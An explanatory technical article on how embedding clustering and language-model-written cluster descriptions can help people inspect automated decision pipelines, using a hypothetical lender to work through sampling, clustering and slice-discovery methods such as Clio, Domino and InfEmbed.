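# Language-model summaries of embedding clusters for inspecting automated decision pipelines

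## What a cluster description is and why a decision pipeline might need one

An automated decision pipeline is a chain of software steps, often including trained models, that decides cases with little or no human review of each one. Lenders run such pipelines on loan applications, insurers on claims, and online platforms on posts that may break their rules. For every case, the pipeline stores a decision record containing the inputs, the intermediate outputs, the decision and any explanation. A cluster description is the name and short summary that a language model writes for a group of similar records, so that a person can learn what the group contains without reading every record.

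### The inspection problem

People who oversee a pipeline usually watch overall figures, such as the approval or error rate, or open individual records. Either method can miss a lot.

A hypothetical lender decides 100,000 loan applications a month. It declines 62% of a group of 1,000 applications that resemble one another in some way, and 30% of all the others. The 620 declines inside the group and 29,700 outside it give an overall decline rate of 30.32%, compared with 30% if the lender had treated the group like everyone else. A slightly different mix of applicants could easily change the overall rate by that much, and if the group appears every month, a chart of the monthly rate will show no change.

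Reading cases does not help much either. A reviewer who reads 200 randomly chosen applications a month should expect two from the group, perhaps one of them a decline, which is too few to suggest a pattern.

Published accounts describe both gaps, though mostly for systems that converse with people rather than systems that decide about them. *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026), an opinion article, argues that chatbot failures such as privacy leaks are hard to find on dashboards that track response times and error rates, but it has no study behind the claim. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) notes that users send AI assistants millions of messages a day, far more than a human team could analyse, and that some coordinated misuse is invisible in any single conversation. Grouping offers a level between overall metrics and single records, where a decline rate of 62%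 across the 1,000 applications is hard to overlook.

### Records, embeddings and clusters

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes to represent a record. Similar records get embeddings that lie close together, which lets software tell which records resemble one another. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, used a small model that outputs 384 numbers for each Twitter biography, while the embeddings in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) have 3,072. With only two numbers per record, each loan application could be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper, with salaried applicants who sent payslips in one region and self-employed applicants who sent bank statements in another.

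A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Picture each embedding as an arrow from the same starting point to its dot. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction, and their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0. Length makes no difference, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

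A clustering algorithm uses such distances to group records into clusters. The k-means algorithm needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It drops k pins on the sheet, assigns every dot to its nearest pin, moves each pin to the average position of its dots, and repeats the last two steps until the pins stop moving. Each pin's final position is its cluster's centroid, the average position of the cluster's members. K-means assigns every dot to a cluster, however odd the record it represents. Miller and Alexander point out that k-means also assumes round clusters.

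Density-based clustering instead groups points that are packed closely together, whatever shape the group takes. HDBSCAN, a widely used density-based algorithm, can find clusters of differing density and leaves isolated points out as noise. It does not need the number of clusters beforehand, which is why Prakash favours it for failures that nobody has catalogued yet. If a cluster is curved, its centroid may lie in a region that contains no points. Grootendorst (2022) warns in *BERTopic*, the paper behind an open-source tool that groups documents by topic, that words chosen for their closeness to the centroid can then misrepresent the cluster.

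With these pieces in place, the path from a decision to a reader has five steps:

1. The pipeline stores a record of each decision.
2. An embedding model turns each record, or a text made from it, into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups records whose embeddings lie close together.
4. A language model receives some of a cluster's members, often with metadata (structured fields such as date, score or region), and writes a name and a short summary.
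5. A person reads the description and decides whether to look further.

Clio, which Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant Claude, is the best-documented system that follows this order.

### From word lists to sentences

Researchers used words to describe groups of texts long before language models could write the descriptions. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced a method, LDA, that treats each document as a mixture of topics. A topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and people usually saw it as a list of its most likely words. *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models* (Blei) prints twenty such lists from the Yale Law Journal. One of them includes "crime", "defendant", "evidence", "guilty", "judge" and "jury". Most readers would call that topic criminal trials, but they have to supply the name themselves because LDA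 doesn't produce one.

Other lists are harder to name. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues showed people a topic's five most likely words and an intruder, a word that was likely in some other topic, and asked which of the six did not belong. One topic from New York Times articles had the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and 87.5% of participants picked "taxis" even though it was one of the topic's own words. The models that best predicted unseen text often had less interpretable topics, so a good statistical fit did not guarantee that people could understand the topics.

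Meanwhile, other researchers were trying to automate the naming. Khandelwal (2025) traces these attempts in *Using LLM-Based Approaches to Enhance and Automate Topic Labeling*. In 2007, Mei and colleagues looked for the label whose word distribution was closest to the topic's. In 2011, Lau and colleagues ranked Wikipedia titles as candidate labels, and in 2016, Wan and Wang extracted whole sentences from a topic's most relevant documents. The neural network in *Automatic Generation of Topic Labels* (2020) produced a label in a single step, without ranking candidates.

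BERTopic changed the grouping more than the labels. It clusters embeddings with HDBSCAN, but its basic output for each cluster is still a list of words. The score of a word t in a cluster c is

W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

where tf(t, c) counts the word's occurrences in the cluster, tf(t) counts them across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. The formula rewards words that are frequent in the cluster and rare elsewhere. Say that A is 20,000 and that "freelance" and "income" each occur 400 times in a cluster, but that "freelance" occurs 500 times overall and "income" 40,000 times. With natural logarithms "freelance" scores about 1,485 and "income" about 162.

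A BERTopic release of February 2023 let users pass these keywords and a few representative documents to a text-generation model, according to a copy of the changelog kept by Safety CLI, a software-security service. Grootendorst explains in *Topic Modeling with Llama 2* that a language model can do much better than "a bunch of independent words", although passing it every document is not computationally feasible. *GPTopic* (2024) also uses a language model to describe topics. Its tool gives the model 500 top words per topic by default, compared with ten to twenty in lists for human readers, and gets back a title and a description. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) defines a topic from the outset as a short label plus one sentence, for example "Trade: Mentions the exchange of capital, goods, and services".

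Most of this work deals with running text, such as news articles, encyclopedia entries and summaries of bills. Decision records also hold many structured fields. The closest precedent for those is *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to describe clusters in data with many attributes for non-experts. Buchmüller and colleagues see the model's ability to bring in knowledge from outside the dataset as an advantage. In an audit of decisions, it also seems to be a drawback, because readers cannot easily tell which part of a sentence came from the records.

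Kozlowski, writing about language models as interpreters of topic models, adopts a distinction between characteristic and descriptive labels. A characteristic label consists of distinguishing terms taken from the documents, and a descriptive label summarises what the documents are about, possibly in words that none of them contains. Descriptive labels are easier to read, but when a language model writes them, they can mention things that occur nowhere in the cluster. BERTopic keyword lists avoid this problem because the software chooses the keywords by counting words in the cluster's documents. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026), a study of Python software packages, lists this kind of hallucination among the risks of model-written topics, and adds that the coherence scores researchers used for word lists do not apply to names.

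### A claim about a whole set

A cluster description is a claim about every record in a set, but the model that wrote it received only some of those records. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, say that an accurate description should be true of every text in the cluster and false of every text outside it. If d(x) is 1 when the description fits record x and 0 when it does not, then d(x) should be 1 for every member and 0 for every other record. For the lender's group, this amounts to 100,000 predictions, 1,000 of them about members.

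The evidence behind those predictions is often thin. Miller and Alexander gave ChatGPT a cluster's ten most frequent words and 20 randomly chosen members. BERTopic's *BaseRepresentation* documentation page lists a default of four documents for one family of models. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which examines a model that controls robots, labels each cluster using only the samples nearest the centroid. Miller and Alexander also caution that a handful of records from a randomly assembled cluster can look coherent, because people tend to see patterns in noise. A plausible name therefore doesn't prove that a cluster's members have anything meaningful in common.

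Wang and colleagues also begin with a subset of the texts, but they then use a second model to check each proposed explanation against every text, and the results determine which texts belong to the cluster. The five steps above contain no such check, because the algorithm fixes the membership before the language model writes a description. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), which groups 363 descriptions of US cities, states that a separate model call names the clusters after the grouping and that none of its statistics use the names. A false description therefore doesn't change the cluster's size or decline rate, so every number beside it can still be correct.

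A true description can mislead as well. Suppose the invented lender's clustering algorithm has grouped the 1,000 similar applications, and a language model given a sample of them writes "self-employed applicants who documented income with bank statements". Forty of these applicants sent statements in a foreign language, which the pipeline's document reader, the software that extracts figures from uploaded files, misreads. Even if the description fits all 1,000 applications, it omits this error. Someone who reads it next to the 62% will probably conclude that the lender treats self-employed applicants harshly, or that its model treats bank statements as weak evidence of income.

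Either conclusion might be right. At the other applications' decline rate of 30%, the cluster would have had 300 declines. It has 320 more than that, and the misread statements can account for at most 40 of them. The misread statements are still the one clear malfunction in the example, and nothing in the description points to them. The language model may never have received one of these records. If the sample is 20 members drawn at random, the chance that it contains none of the 40 is about 44%. When a sample does include one or two, an instruction to summarise what the members have in common makes the model less likely to mention them.

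## How decision records are turned into clusters

A language model that describes a cluster can only report a pattern if the clustering step has grouped the records that share it. For example, a lender's document reader might misread the foreign-language bank statements in 40 loan applications. If the clustering algorithm spreads these applications evenly over twenty clusters of 1,000, each cluster contains two of them, and an accurate summary of any cluster would leave them out. If they make up 40 of a cluster's 50 members, almost any sample will show that the statements are in a foreign language. How the applications are grouped depends on the text the lender embeds, the algorithm and its settings, and whether the decision itself is used in the clustering.

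### Embedding a record or an answer about it

The simplest approach is to embed the whole record. The embedding reflects everything in the text, including its length and any standard wording. The alternative is to ask the same question, called a facet, of every record and embed the answer.

Tamkin and colleagues chose the facets, or attributes, that Clio extracts from each conversation. Ordinary code computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a small language model answers a question about the conversation, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other proper nouns. Clio embeds only this answer, so the question determines which conversations lie close together. A question about the topic produces different neighbours from one about the user's prompting style.

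Four declined loan applications show the effect:

| Application | What is requested? | Why was it declined? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A car loan | Income not confirmed |
| B | A loan for a new kitchen | Income not confirmed |
| C | A car loan | Existing debts too high |
| D | A loan for a new kitchen | Existing debts too high |

Grouping the records by the first question puts A with C and B with D, and a reader would learn from descriptions of those clusters what people want to borrow for. Grouping them by the second puts A with B and C with D, and the reader would learn the lender's reasons for refusal.

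The second question has no answer for approved applications. If the lender leaves them out, every cluster has a decline rate of 100%, and the lender can no longer compare 62% with 30%. The answer also depends on the explanation that the pipeline stored. If the document reader extracted too low an income from a foreign statement, the stored reason is probably "income too low", and the 40 misread applications will be grouped with those of people whose income really was low. A question about the language of the documents would separate them, but someone would have to suspect the problem before asking it. Clio's ban on proper nouns could also hide the cause of an error, since it would remove the name of a bank whose statements all fail. The model that answers the question can also make mistakes, which carry over into the later steps.

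Clio extracts several facets from each conversation, clusters the conversations by one facet and uses the others to break down each cluster. A lender could similarly cluster applications by what was requested and count the decisions and decline reasons within each cluster, which would keep approved applications in the analysis.

Datadog's *Patterns*, a commercial tool for monitoring applications built on language models, lets the customer choose the basis for clustering. It summarises each interaction, embeds the summary, and accepts a free-text instruction such as "Cluster based on the user intent". Without an instruction, it groups interactions by their main goal.

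### What happens to numbers

A loan record is mostly columns, which the lender has to write out as text to use a text embedding model. *TabEmbed* (Qiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern "The [column] is [value].", which gives sentences like "The monthly income is 3200. The loan purpose is car."

Text embedding models handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model passed if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy reached 62% for numbers like 0.5 but was at chance for four-digit integers, the form that monthly incomes often take. The sentences were synthetic, and matching questions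 to answers differs from grouping records. Still, a model that fails this test is unlikely to arrange applications by income.

Qiang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they searched table rows with queries such as "Find records where Status is Active and Price less than 50.25". A search received full marks if a matching row ranked first, half marks if the first match ranked second, and so on down to tenth place. A general embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 36.0 out of 100, and a version with 8 billion scored 40.1. Training the small model on table rows raised its score to 71.7, but some of that gain may come from training on the test's query format, because the same generator produced both sets of queries. Accuracy on classification, which didn't use such queries, rose less, from 62.8% to 67.2%.

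Converting decision records to text can lose information before any model is involved. *TabSHAP* (2026) writes table rows for a language model in the form "age:50 workclass:private" and casts numbers to integers. This is harmless for an age, but debt-to-income ratios of 0.10 and 0.45 both become 0.

One way round this is to keep numbers as numbers. *ConTextTab* (2025), a prediction model for tables, encodes text, dates and numbers separately and combines the results. A lender could do something simpler and append scaled columns to the text embedding. If the text embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two applications is then

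d² = 2(1 − cos) + w² × (sum of squared differences in the scaled columns)

where cos is the cosine similarity of the texts and w is a weight that the lender picks. Suppose two texts have a similarity of 0.9 and the incomes are two standard deviations apart. The text contributes 0.2 and the incomes contribute 4w². With w = 1, income outweighs the text twenty to one. With w = 0.1, it contributes 0.04 and hardly matters. The data alone don't determine the right weight, so the lender is really deciding what "similar" should mean.

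Model outputs such as risk scores need particular care because the decision usually follows from them. If a score is weighted heavily, the clusters will separate the applications by decision. For many audits, it is probably safer to cluster on the text and keep the amounts and scores as metadata to count afterwards.

### Forcing every record into a cluster, or leaving some out

Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering algorithms for Clio but mostly use k-means. They explain that conversations vary continuously, without clear gaps between types, and that k-means works "surprisingly well" at dividing such data into neighbourhoods.

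Loan applications may not form distinct groups, because incomes, purposes and work histories vary gradually. If so, the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary, and two nearly identical applications can receive different descriptions. If there are no clear gaps in the data, HDBSCAN, the density-based alternative, may merge most records into one large cluster or discard many as noise.

Datadog's Patterns first applies UMAP, a method designed to reduce long embeddings to a few numbers while keeping neighbours together, and then clusters the results with HDBSCAN. Interactions that fit no cluster go into a group called Outliers.

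The difference between k-means and HDBSCAN matters most for odd records. If an application arrives with a corrupted file, k-means puts it in the nearest cluster, whose description will probably be false of it. HDBSCAN is more likely to leave it out as an outlier, so no description covers it. A new kind of failure often starts as a few odd records, so anyone who uses HDBSCAN for an audit should read the outliers as well as the clusters.

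### How small a group can be

With k-means, the number of clusters, k, largely determines how small a group can be and still get its own description. If the lender splits 100,000 applications into 100 clusters, the average cluster has 1,000 members. An average of 40 would require 2,500 clusters, and someone would have to read 2,500 descriptions.

Even then, the 40 misread applications might not get a cluster of their own. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between records and their centroids. Splitting a cluster into parts with a and b members, whose centroids are a distance D apart, reduces that total by

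ab / (a + b) × D²

K-means tries to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster centres. Splitting a cluster of 1,000 reduces this sum by 38.4 × D² if the parts hold 40 and 960 points, and by 250 × D² if they hold 500 each, where D is the distance between the two parts' centres. If k allows only one more cluster, separating the 40 applications reduces the sum more than halving another cluster of 1,000 only if the 40 are more than about 2.6 times as far from their neighbours as the halves are from each other. K-means therefore tends to divide large, ordinary groups before it separates small, unusual ones.

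Tamkin and colleagues increase k with the size of the dataset, sometimes to many thousands. They don't publish the values because doing so could reveal how much coordinated misuse would fail to show up as a distinct cluster. This implies that a system like Clio tends to miss groups below a certain size.

HDBSCAN has a similar limit, since the user sets a minimum cluster size and any smaller group becomes noise or part of a larger cluster. Sampling raises the limit further. Datadog caps a Patterns run at 10,000 spans (single logged steps) or 5,000 traces (whole requests) and samples at random above that. A random sample of 10,000 of the lender's 100,000 applications would include about four of the 40.

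### Grouping by the decision or the error

The clustering described so far groups records only by what they are about. An auditor usually cares more about where the pipeline goes wrong, and researchers have built methods that search directly for groups of records on which a model does worse than average. They call these groups slices and the search for them slice discovery.

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods searched metadata, which works only if someone has recorded the relevant field. Later methods search embeddings, and their developers tested them mainly on image classification. Searching metadata may suit decision records better than images. For example, a lender that stores the language of each document can compare decline rates by language.

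A simple way to use errors is to cluster only the failed cases. Datadog suggests this for diagnosing failures, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms its slices only from misclassified cases. As with "why was it declined?", the drawback is that nobody can calculate a cluster's error rate until they find the similar cases that went right. The alternative is to cluster all cases on content and model behaviour together. *AIA²* (2026) argues that clustering on content alone ignores what the model does, while clustering on model outputs alone groups unrelated inputs together.

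All of these methods require a record of which decisions were wrong, which lenders often don't have. A lender can see whether an approved borrower repaid, but not whether a declined applicant would have. It could have people review a sample of declined applications. It could also use the decision itself in place of the error, but the method would then find groups with many declines, whether or not those declines were correct.

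### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, clustered cases on three things at once: the embedding z, the correct answer y and the model's answer ŷ. Their "error-aware mixture model" adjusts a set of slices to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where i runs over the cases and j over the slices. The first two probabilities reward slices whose members resemble one another. The last two reward slices whose members share the same correct answer and the same model answer, such as creditworthy applicants whom the model rejected. The user sets γ. At 0 the method ignores errors and clusters on content, and as γ grows the type of error counts for more.

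To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had a real or simulated model that did badly on a known slice, for example because that slice was rare in the training data. Domino found 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But in photograph settings where the model had learned to rely on a misleading cue, a baseline that sorted cases by correct and predicted answer did better.

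Domino also labeled its slices, choosing from thousands of ready-made phrases. It averaged the embeddings in a slice, subtracted the average for the slice's most common class, and picked the phrase that best matched the result. This requires a model that embeds images and text in the same space. According to the abstract, Domino produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. The detailed results cover only photographs and count synonyms as correct. In those results, the right name ranked first for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of slice, and in the top ten for 49% to 57%.

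These figures are old and measure phrase matching, so they are weak evidence of how well a current language model would name the same slices. LADDER, a later method that *CASPER* (2026) summarises, already uses a language model for part of this task. It retrieves sentences that match the difference between correctly and wrongly classified images, and the language model turns them into hypotheses about what caused the classifier's errors.

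### InfEmbed

A model can fail on similar-looking cases for different reasons, so *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups cases by the training examples that influenced the model's predictions on them. Its method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions to estimate how much the model's loss on a case (a measure of its error) would change if developers retrained it without one training example. The estimates for all the training examples form the case's profile. InfEmbed compresses each profile, to 100 numbers in most of the experiments, and clusters the compressed profiles with k-means.

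If only the last layer of the model counts, the similarity of two cases simplifies to

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

where x is the model's internal representation of a case, y the correct answer and p the predicted probabilities. Suppose two applicants with nearly identical representations would both repay, so y is (1, 0) for each, and the model gives both a 20% chance of repaying. Then y − p is (0.8, −0.8) for both, and the first factor is 1.28. If the model had given the second applicant a 90% chance, the factor would be 0.16. Two similar applicants whom the model misjudges in the same way attract each other strongly, and a correctly judged lookalike attracts them much less.

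On a benchmark built from Domino's settings, InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type. For rare slices in photographs, 65% of the top ten cases in InfEmbed's slices belonged to the known slice, compared with 40% for Domino. On a synthetic benchmark called SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses and the next-best method found 85%, but InfEmbed's false discovery rate was higher, at 15% compared with 7%. Replacing k-means with two other clustering algorithms found 92% and 89% of the weaknesses, so the choice of algorithm made little difference on SpotCheck with the same embeddings.

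The test closest to a text-based decision pipeline used a classifier that sorts news articles into four categories with 93% accuracy. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues formed 25 clusters and looked at those with at least 10 articles and at most 10% accuracy. Nine clusters qualified, and they held more than 90% of the classifier's 475 errors. One contained 45 business articles, all of which the classifier had labelled "world", perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another contained 139 articles, mostly about technology companies, where the reference labels may have been wrong.

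Choosing the number of clusters is awkward when the real question is whether a serious problem exists. A variant, InfEmbed-Rule, lets the user state a rule instead, such as at most 40% accuracy and at least 25 cases. It works as follows:

1. Split the cases into a few clusters, three in the published experiments.
2. Keep any cluster that meets the rule and don't divide it further.
3. Split the others again, and stop when they become too small.

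The method stops as soon as a cluster qualifies, so it returns large slices instead of breaking them into fragments. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it found 25 slices containing 954 images in total. Accuracy on those images was 34.9%, compared with 69% for the whole test set.

One of those slices mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that most harmed the model's predictions on this slice all showed a clock hand, which resembles a snake. The slice makes sense because its errors share a cause, but a language model given only its members would have to find something snakes and clocks have in common. Grouping by cause can therefore make a cluster more useful to an engineer but harder to describe.

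InfEmbed also needs the model's internals and training data, which a lender that buys its scoring model from a vendor may not have. Domino needs only the model's outputs.

### Newer methods and the problem of chance

In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), Yu, Zou and colleagues link each case to its nearest neighbours, then search for a set of cases with high loss and many links to one another. On the public version of Domino's benchmark, 47% to 61% of the top ten cases in their slices belonged to the known slice, depending on the slice type, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. They didn't compare their method with InfEmbed, so it is unclear which is better. *CB-SLICE* also reports large gains over earlier methods, but its method works only with models that predict human-readable concepts and then base their decisions on them.

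In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) study a problem closer to content moderation. They group a toxicity classifier's errors into slices and ask an annotator whether selected errors belong together. On several slices, this gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available information about which errors belong to the slice. A moderation team that already reviews some decisions by hand could plausibly supply that much.

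The field's progress is hard to judge because these benchmarks reward a method for recovering slices that someone defined in advance. Yu and colleagues object that such slices can miss failures that the metadata don't capture. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that a discovered slice may be part of a known one or a combination of several, so the share of slices found depends on the rule for matching discovered slices to known ones. Not every slice needs its own repair, since *HiBug2* (2025) found that fixing one slice also improved accuracy on others that overlapped with it.

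Chance is a more serious problem for anyone who searches many clusters for bad ones. Suppose the lender's true decline rate is 30% everywhere, and it divides 100,000 applications into 4,000 clusters of 25 without looking at the decisions. The probability that a given cluster contains 13 or more declines is about 1.75%, so around 70 clusters will have a decline rate above 50% by chance, and a language model will write a plausible description for each.

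*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check called JANUS for such findings. It takes a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", and measures how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes/no labels at random to estimate how large a difference chance can produce, and uses cases it has set aside to retest the properties that stand out. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool called SliceLine found groups with high error rates, while JANUS confirmed none of the properties the researchers chose to test.

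That result doesn't prove that the errors were random. The samples had only 150 and 115 questions, and in simulations with samples of that size, JANUS rarely confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 percentage points. The procedure also requires that a property proposed from errors be tested on different cases. Clusters from Domino or InfEmbed fail this condition if the lender measures their error rates on the same applications that formed them. The lender could instead form the clusters from one month's applications, assign the next month's applications to them, and measure the error rates on the newly assigned applications.

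## What the model is shown and what it is asked

Once the loan applications are clustered, the lender's software sends a language model instructions and some text about each cluster, in a separate request for each, and stores the name and summary the model returns. The text usually includes a sample of the cluster's applications. It may also include similar applications from outside the cluster and some metadata. The model has no other information about the cluster, so any detail in the name or summary that the text doesn't support is a guess.

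The example is still the cluster of 1,000 similar applications, of which the lender declined 620. Forty of these applicants sent foreign-language bank statements, which the document reader misread.

### Random members

A random sample gives every member the same chance of selection, so on average it has the same mix as the cluster. A small subgroup can still drop out by luck. If the subgroup makes up a share p of the cluster, the chance that n random members include none of it is

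(1 − p)ⁿ

| Subgroup's share of the cluster | Missed by 20 members | Missed by 50 members | Missed by 150 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 4% (the misread applications) | 44% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 5% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 22% |

The formula treats the draws as independent. Drawing 50 different records from a cluster of 1,000 lowers the 13% to 12%. To get the chance of missing the subgroup below 5%, the lender would need to sample 74 records if the subgroup makes up 4% of the cluster, and 149 if it makes up 2%.

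A subgroup can also appear in the sample and go unmentioned. A sample of 50 contains two of the misread applications on average. It contains none 13% of the time, one 27% and two 28%, so the model receives at most two in about two-thirds of samples. If the model is asked what the applications have in common, it can reasonably leave out two of 50. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because six foreign-language statements among 150 applications are still only 4%.

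Several smaller samples may work better than one large one. Wang and colleagues fill each prompt with a different random subset of the texts and ask for eight candidate explanations at a time until they have 30 to 50, then check them against every text. A lender could similarly draw several samples from one cluster. With ten samples of 50, there is about a 39% chance that at least one contains five or more of the misread applications. A model is more likely to mention them when they make up a tenth of the sample.

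Some evidence from a related task suggests that the random draw of examples matters a great deal. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have another model describe a "feature" (an internal pattern that responds to certain texts) from examples of those texts, then score the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the draw, the source of the texts, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording. For one type of score, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance on the smaller of the two models studied. For another, it accounted for 67% and 62% on the two models.

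These percentages are for features and may not carry over to clusters. But van der Ben and colleagues also found that the descriptions stayed similar even when their scores varied substantially. So if ten calls on fresh samples give the lender ten similar descriptions, that is weak evidence that any of them is accurate.

### Members nearest the centroid

Some systems select the members closest to the centroid instead. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) does this to label 64 clusters of text. These members tend to resemble one another more than random members do, so they are easier to summarise, and the label should fit the middle of the cluster well.

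The sample is biased because members far from the centroid never appear. If the foreign-language text moves the 40 misread applications away from the centroid, the chance of missing all of them could be 100% instead of 13%. Calling the model again wouldn't help, because the sample would be identical.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar trade-off for features. Descriptions written from the texts that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific, but they missed part of what the feature responded to. Descriptions written from its whole range of activation were too broad. Distance from a centroid is only loosely comparable to strength of activation, but a lender should probably expect the same trade-off between describing a cluster's typical members precisely and describing all its members vaguely.

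A cluster's most prominent items are a poor guide to what is typical of it. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) sampled 15,000 papers from each of four fields, formed about 100 clusters per field and asked OpenAI models to name them. The models gave vague names more often when the prompt contained only the titles of a cluster's three most-cited papers than when it contained fuller information. In most of the vague cases, those papers didn't represent the cluster. For example, one cancer cluster contained many cardiology terms, but its most-cited papers had none. A lender would make a similar mistake by describing a cluster from its largest loans or from the cases that led to complaints.

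Other rules try to cover more of the cluster. *NILC* (2025), which groups texts by the writer's intent, describes three choices: the most central members, the members least similar to the rest, and a mixture called maximal marginal relevance. The mixture starts with the member nearest the centroid and then adds members that are both relevant and different from those already in the sample. A common version picks the record x with the highest value of

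λ × sim(x, centroid) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity of x to a record already chosen)

where sim is similarity and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5. An application with a similarity of 0.9 to the centroid and 0.95 to one already in the sample scores −0.025. Another with 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.2, so the software picks the less typical one.

*Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) compares four ways to choose which cluster members to show the model. They are picking members at random, picking those nearest the centre, picking those farthest from it, and using k-means++, a procedure that favours records far from those already selected. K-means++ performed most consistently, but the comparison measured how well the resulting clusters matched known categories, so it doesn't establish that k-means++ leads to more accurate descriptions. A spread-out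 sample also exaggerates how common unusual members are, so the model shouldn't use it to estimate what share of the cluster has a given feature.

### Sampling by metadata

A stratified sample takes a set number of records for each value of a metadata field. If the lender stores the language of each document, it can take 48 applications with statements in the lender's language and two with foreign statements. This matches their true shares and removes the 13% chance of missing the subgroup, but the model could still easily overlook two records. Taking 40 and ten would make the subgroup much more visible. The model might then write that a fifth of the cluster sent foreign statements, so the lender would also have to give it the true figure of 4%.

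Stratifying works only on fields the lender stores. It is probably most useful when a stored field is related to a problem nobody has identified.

Suppose the document reader misplaces a decimal point in the foreign statements, so that a monthly income of 3,200 becomes 320. All 40 applications would probably fall in the lowest tenth of the cluster by extracted income, which contains 100 applications. A random sample of ten from that tenth would include four of the 40 on average, and would miss them all less than 1% of the time. The lender can draw this sample without knowing anything about languages, by taking some records with the highest and lowest values of each important number.

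### Records from outside the cluster

A model that is shown only records from the cluster can write an accurate summary that doesn't distinguish them from other records. For example, "applicants who documented their income" might fit every application in a lender's cluster, but also most of the lender's other applications. Contrastive examples, which are similar records from outside the cluster, show the model which descriptions also fit other records. If applicants in the cluster sent bank statements and the nearby applications come from self-employed people who sent tax returns, the model is more likely to mention bank statements.

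The lender has to decide which records from outside the cluster to include. Clio uses the non-members closest to the cluster's centroid, which are the most easily mistaken for members. These could all come from one neighbouring cluster, though, and a name that distinguishes the cluster from that neighbour might fit another just as well. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* draws non-members from several of the nearest clusters. It also asks the model for a title, a description, and criteria for including or excluding texts.

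Contrastive examples can also produce false differences. Suppose 20% of applicants rent their home, both inside and outside the cluster. If the model is shown 50 records from each group, the members will include at least eight more renters than the outsiders about 3% of the time (for example, 14 compared with 6). If the records have 30 unrelated properties of this kind, the lender should expect roughly one such difference per cluster. Asking the model to set the cluster apart encourages it to use that difference in its summary.

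When each cluster is named in a separate call, the prompt doesn't include the other clusters' names, even if it includes contrastive examples. Murray and colleagues therefore check all the names together for duplicates, names shorter than 3 or longer than 50 characters, and names whose embeddings are closer to another cluster's distinguishing terms than to their own cluster's. Their software then repeats the call for each name that fails, adding the rejected name to the prompt as one to avoid. If two clusters have the same name, it replaces both. The process stops when every name passes or after ten rounds.

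This check takes little compute, and a list with four clusters called "Self-employed applicants" would be hard to use. But it only makes the names distinct. If k-means splits a continuous group of the lender's applications into two clusters of the same kind, the model has to name them differently even if there is no meaningful difference between them.

### Clio's labelling prompt

Tamkin and colleagues published the full labelling prompt for Clio in December 2024. For each cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that were nearest its centroid. These summaries were short answers that a smaller model had extracted from the conversations. The labelling model didn't see the conversations, so it couldn't recover details that the answers left out, such as the language of a document.

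The model first wrote a two-sentence summary, then a name of at most ten words. The table lists the main instructions, their apparent purposes, and how each might affect a cluster of loan applications.

| Instruction | Purpose | Possible effect on loan applications |
|---|---|---|
| Write two sentences in the past tense | Keeps summaries short and tied to records that already exist | Leaves little room for exceptions |
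| Name what most of the statements share | Stops one odd record from determining the name | Excludes the misread statements |
| Distinguish the group from the outside examples | Prevents names that fit several clusters | Favours small differences, some of them due to chance |
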